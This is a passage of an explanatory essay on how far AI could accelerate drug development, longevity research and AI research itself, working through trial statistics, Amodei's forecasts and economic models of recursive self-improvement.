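Kelly also thought that people had not yet collected the data they would need, and some of it is hard to collect. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that stops responding to a drug. A doctor can take a sample, but measuring what is in a cell kills it, so the sample shows the tumour at a single moment. Researchers can watch a tumour change in a dish, but a dish lacks the rest of the body. Old records are of limited help, because many laboratories kept them in notebooks or on floppy disks and left out details that later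 turned out to matter.

Kelly doubts that a computer simulation of the body would solve the two problems, because a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A simulation that included every molecule would run more slowly than the body does.

Simulations of the simplest cells support his view so far. In 2025 a team at the University of Illinois simulated the whole life cycle of a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes. The real cell grows and divides in about 105 minutes, but the simulation took several days, even though it left out most of the atomic detail.

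But a simulation can safely leave some things out. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its mass, size and motion, because they know which details don't matter. Kelly's argument therefore rules out a fast and complete simulation of the human body, though a fast and useful one remains possible. Nobody yet knows which details of the body such a simulation could ignore, and researchers would need experiments to find out before they could build it.

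### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it in animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a small number of people. Phase 2 trials give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

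| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% |

The first two rows are estimates that researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated the figures for phase 1 onwards using data on drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The stages take 16 years in total, and only 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. Other estimates differ somewhat; OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years.

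Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients as it did in animals. OpenAI adds that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. It kept rising while computers, gene sequencing and robots for testing compounds became much faster and cheaper, so faster work in the early stages has not been enough to make drug development more productive.

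### What instant discovery would save

The Covid vaccines came close to showing what happens when discovery is instant. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Years of earlier research made that speed possible. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December, eleven months later, although governments were paying for factories before anyone knew whether it worked.

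For an ordinary drug, suppose that AI finds a good molecule instantly but the animal tests and human trials take as long as before. A drug that succeeds would then take 11.5 years instead of 16. A higher success rate would not shorten this further, since the drug in question succeeds anyway. But patients care about how long it takes to get any drug that works. If developers try one candidate after another, the average wait is

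*average years spent on each candidate / share of candidates that win approval*

Most candidates fail before the later trials, so the average candidate takes 10.3 years. With 7.9 per cent approved, that gives an average wait of 131 years for one approval.

| What changes | A drug that succeeds | One candidate after another until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 years | 131 years |
| Discovery is instant | 11.5 years | 73 years |
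| Discovery is instant and phase 2 success doubles to 58% | 11.5 years | 41 years |
| Discovery is instant and every candidate succeeds | 11.5 years | 11.5 years |

The second column excludes molecules that fail before phase 1 and is calculated as if failed trials take as long as successful ones. Instant discovery would save 58 years, and perfect candidates would save another 62. Even then, trials of the one drug would take more than a decade.

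Companies test multiple drugs in parallel. If they tested 30 candidates at once and each had an independent 7.9 per cent chance of approval, they would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one approval within 11.5 years. But candidates for the same disease often fail together. Dozens of Alzheimer's drugs failed over two decades, many of them because they relied on similar ideas about the disease. When researchers all have the wrong idea, they have to learn from one set of trials before they can plan a better one.

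### Drugs that AI helped to design

Rentosertib is the best-known AI-designed drug to be tested in patients. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used software to identify the target protein, TNIK, and design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the last animal tests, compared with the usual four and a half years.

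The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Each patient was randomly assigned to take a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects and other medical problems occurred in 71 per cent of patients in the placebo group and 72 to 83 per cent of patients in each drug group.

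The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, the largest single dose, gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, at 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

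Such results can fade. In a phase 2 trial, a drug from Recursion, another AI-focused company, seemed to shrink malformed blood vessels in the brain over 12 months. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry, counts ten Insilico compounds with permission to start human trials. Transformer reported in August 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Rentosertib still needs larger and longer trials. At the average pace, phase 3 and the regulator's review alone would take four and a half years.

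The best overall figures come from the Boston Consulting Group, which counted at least 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies that had entered trials by January 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Among those with results, 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. If both rates held and drugs passed the later stages at the usual rate, about 18 per cent of the drugs entering trials would win approval, more than twice the normal share. But only ten drugs had phase 2 results, so the true success rate in that phase could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

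Schrödinger, a software company, and Nimbus Therapeutics used physics simulations and machine learning to find zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. In December 2025, Takeda, which had bought the drug, reported success in two large phase 3 trials. A rival drug had already shown that the target was a good one, so this success is stronger evidence of AI's ability to design a molecule than of its ability to understand a disease.

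### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biophysicist, estimates how much AI could accelerate medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei asks how much a task benefits from a smarter worker when everything else stays the same, which he calls the returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and research can likewise be limited by things other than intelligence. In biology, the limits he names are the speed of the physical world, the lack of clear data, the complexity of living things and human constraints such as regulation. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. For example, it might develop cell tests to replace slower animal tests.

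He imagines AI doing everything a biologist does, including directing people and robots in a laboratory. By his estimate, roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or changing living things. A few people make them, and often the same person makes several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searching. He thinks many could have been made earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on hundreds at once. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

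Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat some of them no matter how much they know at the start. This experimental time is the second term of the time formula, so he is defending the moderate claim.

His main example of a late discovery is weaker than it looks. He writes that people had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. In 1987, researchers saw only an odd repeated pattern in some DNA. They recognised it as a likely immune system in 2005, after sequencing enough viruses to notice matching stretches, and an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. Better thinkers might have saved some of those five years, but for much of the time before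 2007, the data were missing. One success brings a scientist money and staff for the next, which may also explain why the same people make several discoveries.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty summarises the cures Amodei predicts, which include the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in half a century and 87 per cent in a century. But much of the decline so far came from people smoking less, which faster discoveries would not speed up.

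### Two years of repeating it

Amodei has stood by the forecast since. At Davos in January 2025, he said that doubling the human lifespan within five to ten years was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In July 2026, he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research.

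A month later, Transformer reports, he admitted on X that most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive and that AI companies had not yet delivered. But he repeated the promise. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs that cure about 95 per cent of patients became available. He therefore has a personal reason to care about speed.

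*Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that the forecast came up again in September, by which time Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. In November, Amodei told potential Anthropic investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved challenges in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*.

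In the essay, the five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He could consistently give the same forecast in 2026 if that period is only now starting. But nobody can hold him to the forecast without knowing when the period began.

### Why a better drug still needs a trial

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designed better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. However good the drug is, it takes time to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals and see what happens to them.

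Amodei's essay contains a partial answer, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statisticians can put numbers on this. In a trial that compares the death rates of two equal groups, the number of deaths needed for a clear answer is roughly

*31 / (ln r)²*

where *r* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth needs about 630 deaths. One that halves it needs about 65, so its trial can be a tenth of the size or finish much sooner. Amodei is right that outstanding drugs would shorten some trials, though 65 people still have to die before the answer is clear.

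Teslo's best counterexample is osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones break easily. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and tests on them predict a drug's effect so well that 83.7 per cent of phase 3 trials succeed. By Amodei's reasoning, companies should be rushing to develop osteoporosis drugs, but only two candidates are in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

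Teslo also thinks the plan to design near-perfect drugs is circular. AI learns mostly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To do much better, it needs data from human trials, which can't arrive faster than the trials run. She wants more small early trials, and points to Australia, where a hospital ethics committee can approve most of them without review by the national regulator. People in the industry told her that patients there get their first dose about twice as quickly as in the United States.

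Several company heads agree with her about where the difficulty lies. Noam Solomon, who runs the biotechnology company Immunai, told Calcalist that getting a drug through trials is a harder problem than discovering it, and that Anthropic lacks the data for it. David Ricks of Eli Lilly was blunter in March, when he said AI was "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). Both men run companies whose expertise would lose value if Amodei were right, though Amodei also has a financial interest because he has shares to sell.

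Regulators will not accept a prediction in place of a trial. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that even a sophisticated model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients, but also that the American regulator, the FDA, should adapt faster. The AI developer Anthropic has opened laboratories and hired biologists, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). The company wants to shorten research and development in the life sciences tenfold, and apparently expects to need experiments as well as faster thinking.

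### Four ways to speed up an experiment

*Think Twice*, Anissimov's reply to Kelly, proposed running experiments faster, learning more from each one, running many at once and choosing them better, and biologists have since tried all four.

As Kelly predicted, efforts to run experiments faster have helped least with the biological processes themselves. Robots can work through the night, which removes the gaps between steps, but the cells still grow at their own pace. Anissimov hoped for artificial chemical networks that would imitate a cell at higher speed, but drug developers still have no such substitute for real cells. Robots also can't do all the work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that no machine yet matches the human hand, which researchers need for tasks such as holding a wriggling mouse pup.

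However, much of the delay in human trials has nothing to do with biology. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, counts information and operations among the sources of delay (MedCity News (2026)). AI can already draft submissions and match patients to trials, and a hospital can recruit faster without speeding up any biological process.

Experiments now yield far more data than they did when Anissimov wrote. In February 2025, Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of gene activity in 100 million individual cells from 50 cancer cell lines exposed to about 1,100 drug treatments. Gordian Biotechnology tests many gene therapies at once in a single sick animal, with different cells receiving different therapies, so it gets many results from one waiting period.

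Researchers hope to use such data to train "virtual cells", models that predict how a real cell will respond. In August 2025, a study in *Nature Methods* tested seven deep-learning models on predicting the effects of switching one or two genes on or off. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding the effects of the two genes together. The models may improve with more data, but in 2025 they could not replace experiments.

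Running many tests at once works very well when each test fits in a small dish. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described how GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the best mixture cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Testing the mixtures one at a time would have meant waiting for results 36,000 times instead of six. But making one protein in a dish is much simpler than curing a patient, and the laboratory could measure success almost at once.

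Adding patients to an experiment is harder than adding lab dishes, but many more patients could take part. Only about 7 per cent of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. If most of them did, developers could test many more drugs at the same time without any advance in biology, though each result would take as long as it does now.

Choosing better experiments could help most, because it raises the success rate. Drugs are 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics links their target to the disease, according to a 2024 analysis in *Nature*. AI can search for such links in far more data than a person could read. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, people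 did the laboratory work, and the project took about two and a half months. The evidence comes only from cells in a dish, so the drug still has to go through clinical trials for this use, which are much slower.

### Markers that give an early answer

A trial can also finish sooner if it measures a surrogate endpoint. This is a marker, such as the size of a tumour, that changes early and stands in for what patients care about. Teslo cites a study that found the FDA accepted surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The same study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year earlier raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

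In December 2025 the FDA accepted the change in hip bone density over two years as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Trials can now measure results after two years instead of waiting three to five, and they need far fewer people, because everyone's bone density can be measured but few people break a bone. But getting the marker accepted took 12 years. Researchers had to gather data from old trials scattered among many companies, and Teslo blames the data's owners, weak funding and a slow approval process more than a lack of scientific skill.

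Markers can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats were a sign of danger. In a trial that later measured deaths, patients taking one of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. AI could suggest better markers and find support for them in old data. But to trust a new marker, people need trials that ran long enough to record both the marker and the outcome it is meant to predict.

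### Why a study of lifespan resists all four

Ageing is the hardest case. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in a rich country, because people saved from cancer soon die of something else. Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Most of that gain, however, came from saving children and young adults, mainly from infections. The longest life on record is still 122 years, reached by a woman who died in 1997.

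A trial could detect a strong drug against ageing fairly quickly. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year. In a trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, a drug that halved the death rate would produce the 65 deaths needed to detect the effect in a little over two years. Teslo says that showing an effect on mortality would take decades, which is too pessimistic for a drug this good. Her estimate is much closer for a drug that cut the death rate by only a tenth. Detecting that effect would require more than 2,800 deaths, and even a trial of 10,000 people would take ten years or longer.

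Halving a 70-year-old's death rate lowers it to roughly that of a 62-year-old and adds perhaps six years of life. That doesn't get anyone near 150, and a two-year trial can't show whether the benefit lasts for eighty years or wears off after five.

None of Anissimov's four methods removes that wait. Researchers cannot make a person live through eighty years faster. More detailed measurements only show how a body has changed so far, and adding volunteers does not make any of them age faster. Kimmel likewise complains that researchers cannot measure primate lifespans at scale. Better choices would at least avoid wasting decades on a bad drug. Researchers could also test drugs on the very old, who die sooner, though a drug that prevents damage might do little for people who already have it.

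A good marker of ageing would help most. Some tests already estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA, but nobody has shown that a drug which lowers the estimate also lengthens human life. To confirm that such a drug lets people live to 150, someone would have to take it and live that long. A 40-year-old who took it in 2035 would turn 150 in about 2145. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without knowing they had done so.

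## AI that improves AI software: when progress feeds on itself

AI research has an advantage over medicine because its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover. Unlike medicine, it also produces better thinkers, which could then do the research that makes the next AI systems better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and each advance could bring the next one sooner.

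More capable AI finds better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. Whether this loop "unquestionably" leads to an intelligence explosion, as I. J. Good thought, depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

Suppose each improvement makes an AI 10 per cent faster at research but takes 20 per cent more work than the one before. The AI keeps getting better, but the second improvement takes 9 per cent longer than the first, and the eleventh takes more than twice as long. If each improvement instead takes only 5 per cent more work than the one before, the eleventh takes 37 per cent less time than the first. At that rate, if the first improvement took a month, an infinite number would fit into 22 months. Something would stop the process before then, but progress could become very fast first.

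### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the number of researchers it took. The number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace required 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. They also found that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily.

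Ideas got harder to find in both chips and the wider economy, and people cite this against an intelligence explosion, but only in the economy would the effect have been large enough to stop one. Over those four decades, the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of components, so if chips had done their own research in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated. In the wider economy, a doubling of research effort came with 13 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, which raises income by about 30 per cent, far less than one doubling.

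AI researchers have also used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, each of which works only once. Even so, AI software has improved quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports that the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that equally good programs needed in 2012. But the number of AI researchers was also growing fast, so we can't tell from these gains alone which side of the line AI is on.

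### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what the loop needs to speed up by itself. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress gets faster even if nobody adds people or chips.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms. If *A* doubles, half the computing power is enough to train an equally capable AI. Let *R* be research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the computing power for experiments. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of *A* is

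*R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Now suppose that algorithms improve by 1 per cent. Because the remaining ideas are harder, progress slows by *β* per cent. But the better algorithms also raise AI capability by *a* per cent, and each per cent of capability raises research effort by *e* per cent. Research effort therefore grows by *e* × *a* per cent, which speeds up progress by *λ* × *e* × *a* per cent. The gain outweighs the loss if *λ* × *e* × *a* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

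*(λ / β) × e × a > 1*

Economists call responses such as *e* and *a* elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers don't have to measure *λ* and *β* separately.

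### What the numbers give

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1. They used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also grown roughly threefold a year.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Training with ten times as much computation has typically raised a model's score by about 15 points. If better algorithms work as well as more computation, a 1 per cent improvement adds 0.065 points. This makes *a* equal to 6.5, because Cunningham and colleagues define capability so that *e* is the rise in research effort for each extra point.

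With a return of 1, the condition becomes

*1 × e × 6.5 > 1*

so *e* has to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

No one has measured *e* directly, but Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

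At 0.59, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms requires 1 per cent more research effort to keep progress at the same rate, but the better AI supplies only 0.59 per cent more. So if a company stopped hiring and buying chips, its progress would slow.

The loop would still speed up progress at a company that kept growing. Each gain leads to a further gain 0.59 times as large, and the series 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. If staff and chips kept growing as before, AI capability would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop, then stay at that pace rather than accelerate further.

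### How firm the result is

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs.

| What changes | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 |
| AI made researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, not threefold | about 0.2 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | about 1.2 |

All of these growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The 1.5-fold figure applies to small models, and the tenfold figure includes improvements to every stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues regard the fourfold gain in productivity as "very likely to be an overestimate", because it comes from people's opinions of their own work. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is only part of research effort. So *e* is probably below 0.09 on average over the period, but the return to research could be well above 1.

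Cunningham and colleagues think *e* is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, while the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had almost no effect. The average over 16 points would not show such a rise if most of the gain came with the latest models. To meet the condition, research effort would have to double about every five points.

A loop that passes the threshold can also drop back below it. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other costs as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, with AI first improving the parts of training where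 it can easily check its own results.

Two experiments suggest how such a spurt might start and end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But in July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested AI agents on code that many people had already spent a long time improving. The agents found some speed-ups cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People were still finding improvements, at around $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed.

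### If AI took over the whole job

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI could do all the research at an AI company. They were interested in a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better software alone while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data.

They measured the loop by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time total research to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They compared the growth of AI software with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. This is consistent with the figure of 0.59 because in their scenario AI supplies all the thinking, so doubling software quality doubles the supply of researchers. In 2026, people still do much of the work, so better AI adds less.

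In a follow-up five months later, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast progress would become. They imagined a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's cognitive labour, the thinking work in research, by 900. But they expected software progress to be only about 8 times as fast at first, with a plausible range from 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and still need computing power for their experiments.

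What happens next depends on *r*. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from a study of computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduced it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy ideas that come with bigger machines, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse as a field matures. Several of these steps are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*.

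In their model, each doubling of software takes

*2^(p(1/r − 1))*

times as long as the one before, where *p* is about 0.3 in their central case and allows for duplicated work and the need for experiments. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. Progress would slow again as software approached its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 further factors of ten. In the central case, therefore, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in the number of researchers, and the loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down.

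Their forecasts depend largely on the size of that jump. They assume that software accounts for half of ordinary AI progress and chips for the other half. Without new chips, software would have to improve six times as fast as usual to fit three years of ordinary progress into one. Their central estimate of the jump is eightfold, which is enough, and they put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one at about 60 per cent. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve twenty times as fast as usual, and they put the chance of that at about 20 per cent. They think thirty years of progress in one would require a major new approach to AI.

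Both probabilities assume that AI has already fully automated the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

Davidson and Houlden's result favours the moderate claim over the strong one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered days or weeks plausible. In their central case, Davidson and Houlden find that 900 times as much thought makes software progress 8 times as fast. That speedup is far smaller than a believer in thinkism would expect, but it would still fit about four years of AI progress into one.

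### The tasks that only people can do

These models add up research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough poor researchers can match any good one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His October 2026 model therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do.

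AI progress then has two parts. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so if AI became infinitely productive at everything it could do, the tasks left to people would still limit the whole. The most that a company could achieve, compared with its human researchers working alone, would be

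*1 / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))*

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At *σ* = 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which allows a good deal of replacement.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit if *σ* = 0.61 | Limit if *σ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 2 times |
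| 20% | 62 times | 5 times |
| 10% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 1% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every task, provided the share of tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough and AI becomes more efficient. If a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, each task gets less computing power, and only greater efficiency can make up for that. The slower of these two kinds of progress determines the result.

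He divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. If efficiency grew 7 per cent more slowly, the explosion would not happen.

The human-only share is harder to measure, because no one has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast this share shrinks. The horizon is the length of task that an AI succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Short tasks are much more common than long ones in METR's collection, and Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of this trend that came from more computing power, he gets a return of about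 3.5, well above 1.

This calculation assumes that long tasks in AI research are like the software tasks in METR's collection, only longer, and that length makes a task hard for AI. But a good researcher may need only an afternoon to choose a research direction, and AI might still do it badly.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ more than tenfold. Learning the true figure would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other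 inputs together.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so an explosion could be less likely than these results suggest. It also treats AI that is far better than any person at choosing experiments as only more efficient, so an explosion could instead be more likely.

### More code and more progress

All these models require an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Companies have published many figures, but most of them measure something else.

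In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Anthropic's securities filing in October, Claude's share passed 90 per cent in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

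Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. People also ask for less valuable work when code takes little effort to produce. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Someone also has to review the code, and Anthropic expects review to slow AI development if people can't keep pace with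 Claude.

However, extra code has some value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. It divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far Claude had automated each one. In September it reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli could not estimate the human-only share from these data because Anthropic published only the totals. The figure measures who leads the work, and AI could lead a quarter of it without speeding up the rest.

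OpenAI's best-known figure, which it reported in July 2026, is a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents within the company. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The rise shows that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it does not measure how much they discover.

Such spending is still a clue to *e*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating *e* by multiplying the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. By that estimate, *e* would reach the threshold of 0.15 only if the company spent somewhere between half and all of its research budget on running AI. But the factor comes from a 2023 study, and current AI systems may make much better use of extra capability.

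### What people say about their own productivity

In a survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. The median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR had expected this figure to be higher than the one for value, since people who work faster also take on less valuable tasks. When asked one consistent question, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

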